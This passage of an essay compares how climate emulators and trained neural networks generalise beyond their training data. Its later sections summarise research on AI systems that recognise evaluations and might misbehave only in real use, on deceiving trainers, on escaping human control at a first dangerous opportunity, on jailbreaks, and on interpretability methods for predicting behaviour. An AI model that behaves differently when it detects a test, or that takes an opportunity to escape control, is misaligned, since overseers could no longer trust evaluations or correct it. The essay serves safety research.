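2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

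X and X′ are random states from one season, Y and Y′ are random states from the other, and E is the average. The distance is zero only if the two seasons have the same distribution.

The error ratio rose with the distance, and this pattern held across regions, seasons, groups of output variables and network designs. There were exceptions, and for some outputs a model trained on another season even did better than one trained on the test season.

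To check whether seasonal change can stand in for climate change, the team trained 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall in ERA5. In one test, they trained the networks on the cool season and tested them on the warm season. In the other, they trained them on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that handled the change of season better also tended to handle the 40 years of climate change better. The relation became unreliable where climate change had been small compared with the seasonal shift.

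Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the underlying physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, which covers one set of learned parameterizations and no emulators of the whole atmosphere. Their test is also harsh, since any model in actual use would be trained on the full year, including summers, rather than on winters alone.

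The seasonal test can reveal that a network has learned a relation specific to winter even though the physics is the same all year. A network that passes could still fail in 2100, because carbon dioxide levels are almost the same in summer and winter, and no present summer is as hot as the hottest future ones. A season is also too short for the deep ocean to respond.

### An ocean under a different orbit

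Past climates allow a longer test. About 6,000 years ago, in the mid-Holocene, Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the year. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a preindustrial simulation by CESM2, the climate model with the ice-crystal error. They gave the emulator the sunlight, winds and surface heating from CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation and compared its simulated ocean with CESM2's.

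At most 0.01 per cent of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities in any region fall outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a CESM2 run near doubled carbon dioxide. Subel and Zanna call their test out-of-sample but in-distribution because the timing of the seasons and the pattern of surface forcing were new, while most individual values were within the training range.

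The emulator's output could match CESM2 just because the surface heating and winds already determine the upper ocean. To check for this, Subel and Zanna built two comparison models that compute ocean temperature directly from the surface conditions, without using the ocean's previous state. One is a neural network like the emulator, and the other is a linear formula applied separately at each location. The table gives the correlation of each model's changes with those in CESM2.

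| Change from preindustrial to mid-Holocene | Emulator | Network without memory | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Temperature variability, upper 200 m worldwide | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Average temperature, upper 1,000 m of the tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Average temperature, upper 150 m of the Atlantic | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

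The first two rows are good evidence that the emulator had learned some ocean dynamics that transferred to a new orbit. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because a network with no memory did about as well. The emulator also underestimated most changes. For the seasonal range in the first row, it produced about two-thirds of the correct amplitude, although it reproduced the seasons of its training climate almost exactly.

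The emulator did much worse below the surface layer. The correlation for global average temperature change was 0.37 in the upper 200 metres and 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 metres. In CESM2, whole ocean basins cooled slowly, but this cooling did not build up in the emulator. This may be partly because its training climate was stable, with few examples of an ocean drifting towards a new state. The deep ocean matters for projections because how fast it takes up heat affects how fast the surface warms.

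Subel and Zanna also saved the emulator at many stages of training. Most of these versions had errors between 0.18 and 0.36 °C on held-out data from the training climate, but within that range their skill at predicting the mid-Holocene change varied widely. In one training run, the correlation for the Pacific was 0.64 to 0.70 during roughly the first 45 passes through the data and averaged 0.12 later. In some runs, versions with smaller errors on the training climate predicted the change less well. The common practice of choosing the version with the lowest error can therefore result in a poor model for climate projection.

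Subel and Zanna took the table's emulator results from an early stage because the mid-Holocene test had shown that later stages were worse. Someone projecting the climate of 2100 would have no such test for choosing a stage.

### Trends in the real atmosphere

Agreement with CESM2 shows only that an emulator reproduces CESM2. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, instead tested ACE2 and NeuralGCM against the recorded climate. They ran each model 37 times with observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and compared its trends from 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5 and in conventional models run in a similar way. They counted a trend as captured if the ERA5 value lay within the middle 90 per cent of a model's runs.

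Both learned models reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic, though probably in large part because they were given sea ice and sea temperatures. They also reproduced the warming of the tropical upper air, which conventional models overestimate. Researchers have linked that overestimate to the parameterization of convection, and the two networks may have learned a better substitute from six-hour weather changes.

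Results were more mixed for trends in heat extremes. Both learned models captured the trend in western Europe but underestimated it in the southwestern United States. NeuralGCM captured the trend in the Midwest, but ACE2 did not. Neither model captured the drying of arid regions, although both generally came closer than conventional models.

ACE2 often did better than NeuralGCM, even though only NeuralGCM solves the flow equations. But ACE2's training data included 1940 to 1995 and most years after 2010, so even the years left out had a climate between those of the earlier and later training years. Correlative models often do best in such conditions, as MaxEnt did within Australia, so the result doesn't show that a physical core is useless in a new climate.

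### When carbon dioxide and sea temperature separate

Another limitation of the historical record is that carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together, so an emulator can attribute warming to either and still fit the data. The annual mean and winter minimum posed the same problem in the frost example.

Beucler and colleagues describe a test of a version of ACE2 trained on simulations of recent history. Researchers gave it the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The air warmed much less in ACE2 than in SHiELD, the physical model it was meant to reproduce. The network had apparently learned to predict part of the warming directly from the carbon dioxide level.

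A second version, ACE2-SOM, learned from simulated climates with one, two and four times present carbon dioxide, each run until it had settled. It then reproduced a climate with three times the present level, which was not in its training data. It matched the frequency of extreme rain, and how that frequency increased with warming, better than SHiELD did on a coarser grid. This success was interpolation, because three lies between two and four and the ocean had again had time to warm.

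When researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in the emulator ACE2-SOM, its atmosphere reached its final, much warmer state within about 90 days, far ahead of the ocean beneath it. This jump violates the conservation of energy. A real ocean would delay most of the warming for years. The emulator had been trained only on climates in which high carbon dioxide came with a warm ocean.

More data of the same kind would not have helped, so the developers ran SHiELD with gradually rising sea temperatures and randomly chosen carbon dioxide levels, which made the two vary independently. An emulator trained on a mixture of these and the earlier simulations separated their effects better, including in combinations it had not been trained on. It kept most of the accuracy of its two predecessors on the tests where each did best, with about 25 per cent fewer training samples than either.

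Simulations can thus do for an emulator what the freezer experiment did for the plant, but the results come from another model. An emulator trained on the original CESM2 would probably inherit its excessive climate sensitivity, even if it matched CESM2 well in tests. It could run far more simulations with the same amount of computing, but those runs would not be independent evidence about the real climate. The new training data also varied only some of the relevant causes, leaving out changes in pollution particles and in other greenhouse gases.

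Training on warm simulations also helps with downscaling, which adds local detail to coarse climate projections. In a benchmark that Beucler and colleagues cite, networks trained only on the historical climate could underestimate future changes, and adding warmer climates to the training data improved the networks.

### Inputs that change less with warming

Another remedy is to change the inputs so that their values in a warmer climate stay closer to the range in the training data. Tom Beucler and colleagues proposed this in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2024), for example by replacing the amount of water vapour with relative humidity. At 80 per cent relative humidity, air contains about 19 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 28 °C and about 24 grams at 32 °C. If 19 grams is the most in the training data, a network that receives the amount of vapour has to extrapolate at 32 °C,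 whereas one that receives relative humidity has an input of 80 per cent at both temperatures.

The calculation uses the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, so the modeller supplies physics that the network would otherwise have to learn. The transformation also relies on relative humidity staying roughly constant, as Manabe and Wetherald assumed in 1967. The new input must also be one that the process depends on. Relative humidity is a sensible input for predicting whether cloud forms, but the heat released by condensation depends on the amount of water, so a network that computes heating still needs that information in some form. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues list such transformations among the methods that have improved performance in a changed climate.

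Their own remedy uses physical knowledge to divide up the task. To predict radiation at the ground, they used separate networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each only the inputs relevant to it. They compared these with ordinary networks and with a simple physical model that had 38 adjustable parameters, training every model on June to August and testing it on all seasons. The physical model was the least accurate in June to August but lost the least accuracy in other seasons. The divided networks lost more accuracy than the physical model but less than the ordinary networks.

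The Climate Modeling Alliance, which is building a hybrid model called CliMA, decides process by process how much to learn from data. It uses a learned model for snow because the snow conditions expected in a warmer world plausibly already exist across today's latitudes and altitudes. Clouds respond to temperature and also directly to greenhouse gases, and temperature and greenhouse gases have increased together. CliMA therefore computes radiation from physical laws and uses learned models for small-scale processes such as the mixing of air between clouds and their surroundings.

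## What would a process-based model of a trained neural network have to predict?

How a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data is a question for every trained neural network, including those in climate emulators, chatbots and software agents. A climate scientist or an ecologist would look for a process-based model to answer it. It is less obvious what such a model could add for a neural network, because researchers already know every step of the network's computation.

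### A law known exactly

A neural network does arithmetic on its inputs using stored numbers called weights. A typical unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and replaces any negative total with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Large networks combine many such units in layers. A language model, for example, converts text into numbers and uses billions of weights to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the error on examples.

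The smallest-scale rules of a trained network are known exactly, because anyone who has the weights can repeat each multiplication. Climate modellers have to approximate the flow equations and use fitted formulas for cloud droplets, and nobody has an exact equation for a bud. Anyone who can supply a strange input can see what the network does with it just by running it, whereas testing whether the plant in the frost example survives −14 °C requires putting it in a freezer.

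### What running the network leaves out

Researchers cannot safely test a network on some inputs, and they cannot know others in advance. To test directly whether a software agent would misuse full control of its servers, a company would have to give the agent that control. An agent's inputs also depend on what it has already done. If it spends a day repairing software, it reads thousands of files and error messages, many of which exist only because of its own earlier changes. Predicting the day's work would require a model of the company's computers as well as the network's weights.

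Running a network also gives one answer per input, whereas a safety claim usually covers a whole class of inputs, such as every request for help with a chemical weapon. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments, so testers can only run a sample. If 10,000 randomly sampled prompts produce no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million prompts a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. The limit also holds only for prompts like those in the sample, and people trying to cause a failure will write different ones.

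Finally, developers want predictions about networks they have not trained yet, because they have to choose the size, data and training method first. They can measure smaller networks and extend the trend, which is a correlative approach. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) gives a reason for caution, drawing on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argues that a change in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. A theory of training would have to predict such changes from the training set-up.

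A useful process-based model of a network would describe it at a coarser level than individual weights. Air molecules obey well-known laws, but meteorologists predict the weather from pressure, temperature and wind because nobody could track the molecules. A model of a network needs similar quantities that summarise billions of weights and still determine what the network will do. Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks are looking for these quantities.

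### Getting it right the first time

These predictions matter most where nobody can undo a failure. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers can train and test the system only on safe inputs, but it must also behave well on dangerous ones, starting with the first. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Ecologists would recognise it as a problem of transferability, but they can usually collect new data and try again when a forecast fails.

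Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes the problem very hard. He is confident his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and the first Moon landing succeeded. An AI system also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, which are a much smaller set than all conceivable ones.

Testers may also be unable to judge whether a complicated action was good, and even when they can, training may fail to produce the behaviour they want. Many harmless inputs are unavailable, since no one can yet show a system a world in which somebody has really cured cancer. Safe inputs also become scarcer as systems become more capable. For example, a system good enough at hacking has dangerous options on most ordinary computer networks.

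Even so, Carlsmith expects a great deal from the study of behaviour. People predict one another mostly from behaviour, and controlled experiments on people are slow, expensive and restricted by ethics. Researchers can quickly test an AI system on an enormous range of safe inputs. When they find a bad behaviour, they can vary the input to isolate what triggers it, then repeat all the tests after each change in training. This is better than fitting a correlation to existing records, because an experimenter who changes one thing at a time learns about causes even without looking inside the system.

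In one of his examples, developers train a system never to press a button that would give it more computing power, but the training includes no fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict how the system will act with Dolphins fans, the developers can also exclude fans of several other teams from training and then test whether it still avoids the button with them. If it does, they have little reason to expect it to act differently with Dolphins fans. Researchers did much the same with learned climate parameterizations, training them on winter and testing them on summer.

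Carlsmith points out that this method is limited because the step from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any step developers can rehearse. The seasonal test had the same limit. He recommends that developers at least take one step at a time, increasing a system's capabilities while it has no dangerous options and testing it again before giving it any. He also wants researchers to combine behavioural experiments with the study of internal processes in a mature science of AI generalisation, but he suspects that some uncertainty about new capabilities will always remain.

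### Minds without a theory

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, is much more pessimistic. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) recalls that AI researchers once tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition, and that the field now trains enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without one. He thinks the researchers who study the internals of networks are laying a foundation for such a theory but are far from finished.

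He would accept two kinds of evidence that someone understood these systems. One is writing by hand small programs that do things only training has achieved so far. The other is identifying a network's strange failures before anyone finds them by trial and error, which would be a forecast like Hansen's after Pinatubo.

Soares expects even a good theory to be unreliable at its first critical use. He imagines testing a future dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. The townspeople can still beat him up or take the job away, so his good conduct there is poor evidence of what he will do when he commands an army.

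His example from physics is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries and is still good enough to put a satellite into orbit. The momentum of a body of mass m and speed v is actually

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light, and Newton's formula is just mv. At a satellite's 8 kilometres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, the true value is 15 per cent higher. Before Einstein, the warnings amounted to a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

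Newton's formula doesn't indicate where it stops working, but a nineteenth-century engineer could have noticed that nobody had tested it on a projectile moving anywhere near the speed of light. A range check gives this kind of warning. AI developers can also know that they are about to give a system powers it has never had, even if they can't predict what it will do with them.

One reader commented under Soares's essay that it was odd to call the field less scientific now that it had working systems to study. The reader cited the Wright brothers, who found much of the published aerodynamics wrong, collected their own measurements, and worked out how to steer once they had a capable glider. This is a good argument for experiments, but the Wrights could repair a glider after a crash, and Soares's objection concerns the first attempt at which nobody can repair a failure.

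### Findings that outlast their first examples

Experiments on present networks may still be informative about future ones, despite Steinhardt's warning about qualitative change. In a follow-up essay, also from 2022, he argued that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, even across such changes.

Steinhardt's best example is a weakness that researchers discovered in 2013. They could make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Networks have changed a great deal since then, as developers began to train them on broad data before specialising them and large networks became able to pick up a new task from a few examples. As far as Steinhardt knew, every network still had the weakness, and the best partial remedy was still to include such altered inputs in training. Carlsmith noted in 2025 that developers could not make language models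 immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Jailbreaks are a related weakness, so this finding has lasted fairly well.

The amount of data a network needs is another example. From about 2016, researchers found that networks trained first on broad data needed fewer examples to learn a particular task, and that more and better broad data reduced the number further. Anyone who extended that trend would have correctly expected later networks to learn from a handful of examples.

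Steinhardt also made a bolder prediction about unfamiliar inputs. If the training data are diverse and the network is highly accurate on them (97 per cent or more on a yes-or-no task), he expects it to generalise in one of a few plausible ways. A network trained on American streets might ignore the text on a French road sign or treat the sign as a similar American one, but it is unlikely to behave randomly.

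A plausible generalisation can still be wrong, as the frost example and FourCastNet's forecasts of strong storms showed. Steinhardt argues that having only a few candidate generalisations makes the problem manageable, because a little extra information can pick out the right one. The freezer experiment provided such information. If an AI system might be deceiving its trainers, its outputs can't provide this information, so he hopes that better tools for examining networks will.

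He supports his case with the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. One member, Max Delbrück, came from physics and found the fruit fly too complex for experiments, according to a reference page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university. The group's work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which cut DNA and became the basis of genetic engineering, although sceptics had thought viruses were too simple to reveal much about larger organisms. Jacques Monod later worked out how a bacterium switches a set of genes on and off, and the basic idea also applied to organisms with trillions of cells.

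All life shares an ancestry, which helps explain why these findings transferred. Steinhardt accepts that networks have no common descent, but says that the reason a finding generalises is often clear only in hindsight. A more serious objection, raised by a reader, is that the phage group already knew a good deal about humans and was looking for mechanisms that humans might share. Aliens who had seen only bacteria, by contrast, might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

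The objection is strong because biologists could also check each finding in mice and people and discard those that failed. AI researchers can run such checks on every new network, but only after it exists and only on safe inputs. Steinhardt's examples therefore give good reason to study present networks, but much weaker reason to trust a particular finding in a case nobody can check.

### Conditions for extrapolation

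Climate models extrapolate best where several conditions hold, and only some of these hold for networks.

| Condition | Climate | Ecology | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale laws are known | Mostly, except for clouds | For a few processes | Exactly |
| A large-scale law limits the result | Conservation of energy | Rarely | None known |
| New conditions consist of familiar parts | Mostly | Partly, but neighbours and pests change | In part |
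| Researchers can experiment on the system itself | No | On single organisms | Yes, on safe inputs |
| The system stays the same | Its laws do | Species can evolve | Only until the next training |

The most important difference from climate modelling may be that researchers have no large-scale law for neural networks. Manabe could estimate how much doubled carbon dioxide would warm the Earth without knowing where clouds would form, because the Earth's energy budget has to balance. Researchers have no similar constraint on how much a network's behaviour can change between inputs.

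The argument from familiar air is also weaker for networks. A prompt about an unprecedented situation uses ordinary words and is processed with the same weights as any other prompt, but parts of the network may have no effect until a particular combination of inputs arrives. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 20) gives zero for every x up to 20, so tests in that range can't show what the rest of the network does with its nonzero output. A person can work this out from the weights if the network has only a few units, but reading billions of weights tells a person very little.

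Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than the climate. Researchers can copy a network, run it a million times from the same starting point and change any weight or activation, whereas climate scientists have only one Earth and a few volcanic eruptions that serve as natural experiments.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a forest doesn't grow differently because an ecologist is evaluating a forecast. Carlsmith remarks that very few sciences have to deal with a subject that is trying to mislead them. A system could also distort the results without intending to, because training produced different behaviour in situations that look like tests.

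This resembles the frost example, in which two temperatures always varied together. Suppose one system refuses every dangerous option, and another refuses only when the situation looks like a test. If every test is recognizable as a test, both systems will pass, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Current models can often tell evaluations from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of AI systems being evaluated and 333 records of systems in real use. They showed these to 12 language models and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from an evaluation. Each record's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest had the highest AUC.

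Suppose a system correctly classifies 80 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of real situations (an AUC of about 0.88 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width). If it misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests, it would misbehave in 2 per cent of tests and 8 per cent of real situations. Tests would then understate the rate in real use by a factor of four. Tests can also overstate it, since a system may behave worse in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

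Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise an evaluation when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They cite experiments, however, in which changing a network's internal signals of being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour. Their scores also depend partly on irrelevant features. Among records of real use, the identity of the model that wrote each record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the records seemed, and the team could only partly correct for this.

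Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six openly available models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, although the internal activity of all six differed between tests and ordinary conversations. Some commercial models mention being tested much more often. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

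One remedy is a more realistic test, in which the system seems to have a dangerous option but doesn't. Carlsmith doubts that developers can depend on such tests, because a system more intelligent than its testers may realise that the option is fake. Some situations, such as a world after decades of technological progress, are also much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. He suggests that researchers might instead directly alter the system's internal representation of its situation, but they would first have to find that representation in the weights.

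## Can a network's internal mechanisms predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

To predict a network's behaviour from its internals, researchers first have to find the internal quantities that determine that behaviour. In 2023, researchers did this almost completely for one very small network. Explanations of language models cover far less of each network, but researchers have tested some of them on unfamiliar inputs.

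### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

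The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

The team then worked out from the weights how the network adds. It first turns each number a into a rotation:

angle = 360° × k × a / 113

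It does this at several frequencies k, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.

Next, the network combines the rotations of a and b into the rotation for a + b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that sums wrap around automatically on the circle, because a full turn changes nothing. At k = 1, for example, 100 and 50 become 318.6° and 159.3°. They add up to 477.9°, which is the same position as 117.9°, the angle for 37.

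Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score, roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

added up over the five frequencies. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the score is 5. One frequency would not be enough. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too small has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The other four frequencies bring its total down to 1.4. (The real network weights the frequencies somewhat differently.)

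Nanda and colleagues tested this account using ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what changes. The network did no better than chance after they removed the five key frequencies. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved its performance, and replacing its output scores with a weighted version of the formula above also reduced its error.

The explanation covers every possible input because the trigonometric identities hold for every a and b. The team also measured how well the network would do using only its key frequencies. This improved steadily before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped, revealing progress that was not yet visible in the network's answers. The measurement wasn't quite a forecast, because the team had identified those frequencies by studying the finished network.

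Success on this task is weak evidence about extrapolation to an open-ended domain. The training pairs were a random sample of the whole domain, so in the terms used for species models the network was interpolating. It has no symbol for 200, and the explanation doesn't cover what it would do with one. Researchers could also check their explanation on all 12,769 pairs, but nobody can list every input to a language model or write a formula for the right answer to most of its tasks.

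Even in arithmetic, researchers may need the right mathematics to recognise a mechanism. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messier method that involved every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the wrong choice of analysis. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one base number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. When the numbers are described by their exponents, the analysis shows the network adding those exponents with only a few frequencies. Number theory already provided this description, but there is no comparable theory of writing a letter or repairing software.

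### Testing a language model's usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, set a more modest goal. They tried to predict whether a language model's answer would be correct after a change in conditions, without explaining the whole model. Most of their tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, on five tasks:

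- **Names:** two people are in a story and one of them gives something away. The model has to name the other.
- **Prices:** the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- **Cities:** the model names the country a city is in.
- **Exam:** the model answers multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra.
- **Harry Potter:** the model has instructions to act as if it does not know the books, then has to say which book a passage comes from. It is correct if it doesn't reveal the answer.

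For each task, the team changed details that should not affect the right answer, such as the currency symbol or the wording. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, because a method for predicting errors can be tested only if the model makes some.

They compared three sources of information. The first was confidence, the probability the model gives to its own output. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). A probe can use any feature that correlates with correct answers, whether or not the model uses that feature to produce them. The third was features that earlier research had shown to play a causal role in the task.

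The most successful causal method was counterfactual simulation. On the names task, it works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a hypothesis about prompts that the model answers correctly. Somewhere inside, the model records whether the answer is the first or the second name, and it then outputs the name in that position.
2. They search for this record in the activations. An algorithm copies part of the activations from one prompt into the model's run on another and adjusts the choice of part until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In a story where Mary is the first name and the correct answer, copying in a record of "second" should make the model answer John.
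3. They run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, for example one with Chinese names, and save the part of the activations that should contain the record.
4. They copy this saved part into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. Each time, they check whether the output is the name in the expected position.
5. They average the results. If most of the swaps work, they predict that the answer to the unfamiliar prompt is correct.

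If the Chinese names have disrupted the usual mechanism, the saved part won't contain a clear record and the swaps will tend to fail.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by AUC-ROC, which ecologists call AUC. Here it measures how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows one changed condition per task, with results for the best confidence score and for a probe on the last token, or word fragment, of the prompt.

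| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

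Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The gain was large on the names and prices tasks, whose mechanisms researchers understand well. On the Harry Potter task, the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Counterfactual simulation, the causal method, had no such general advantage under the original conditions. On the prices task, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. With a new currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. MaxEnt and the process-based plant model showed the same pattern when ecologists applied them outside Australia.

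Another experiment on the cities task varied how unusual the prompt was. Each prompt began with two worked examples, both using cities from the same country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC-ROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

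### What the method needs

These results are good evidence that causal features transfer better than arbitrary ones, but someone must find the mechanism before the method can be used. For the exam, the researchers knew only how the model chooses among the answer options, not how it solves a problem in algebra or law. Under the original conditions, confidence predicted correct exam answers slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

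Some features in the model's early layers strongly affected its answers but predicted errors poorly, so a causal role is also not enough to make a feature useful for predicting errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The new conditions were also fairly mild. The team changed only details that left the task and its proper solution the same, so they did not test whether a mechanism found in one task predicts behaviour in another. A few lines of ordinary code could perfectly check the answers to the names and prices tasks. That makes these tasks good for testing the method, but such a method would be most valuable where nobody can check the answer.

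The most serious limitation for safety is that researchers have to run the model on the unfamiliar input before they can examine its activations. Counterfactual simulation could flag a doubtful answer before anyone relies on it. But it can't predict what an AI system would do with an opportunity too dangerous to give it, unless researchers find a safe input that produces the same internal state.

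### Predicting without a cause

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined networks only on familiar inputs and predicted how they would classify unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One checks only that a string has as many opening as closing parentheses, while the other also checks that they are properly nested.

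| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Kind of string in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes |
| (())) | no | no | yes |
|)( | yes | no | no |

The two rules here play the same role as the two temperatures in the frost example. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but the networks gave different answers on strings of the third kind. Most consistently followed one of the two rules. A few used only the first symbol, which they did not do on familiar strings.

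The team looked for a sign of each network's rule in its attention heads, the components that determine how much the network draws on each earlier symbol. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested, it contains at least one point where the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones. Some of the familiar strings have such points too. Some heads consistently gave these points either more attention or less attention than all other points. Networks with at least one head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

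The same approach worked on English questions. The team trained 79 networks to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main clause's auxiliary, so moving either one gave the same result. Networks with a head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary tended to move the correct auxiliary in new sentences, where it was no longer the first.

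Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads caused the behaviour by forcing the parenthesis networks to spread their attention evenly. One common type of head always attended to points where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and networks with these heads got worse at applying the nesting rule when their attention was evened out. The other common type switched its preference depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads got better at applying the rule, so the heads had been working against it even though their presence predicted that a network would apply it. In the question networks, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

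These results show that a feature can predict a behaviour without causing it. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm because both depend on air pressure. Something in training may similarly produce both the attention pattern and the nesting rule. The team suggests that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

However, predicting from such a sign relies on a correlative model, with networks in place of sites. It should work for another small network trained in the same way. A much larger network with different training data would be a no-analog case, and the attention pattern might no longer correlate with the same rule. Causal knowledge could still help there, as it helped Huang and colleagues predict individual errors within one model, rather than differences between many models.

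Causal tests also have limits. Forcing attention to be even reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues think backup mechanisms may compensate on familiar inputs and fail on others. A researcher who tested a component only on familiar inputs could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

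### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Huang and colleagues had to know what to look for. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would remove this requirement by finding a model's concepts automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each latent would correspond to one concept the model uses.

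If latents capture the model's concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less able to learn coincidences in its training data, and so should work better on new data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this by training classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, one of the company's open models. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like its word count. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises from those used in training.

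An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new data. A classifier using one of the autoencoder's latents could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a classifier fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

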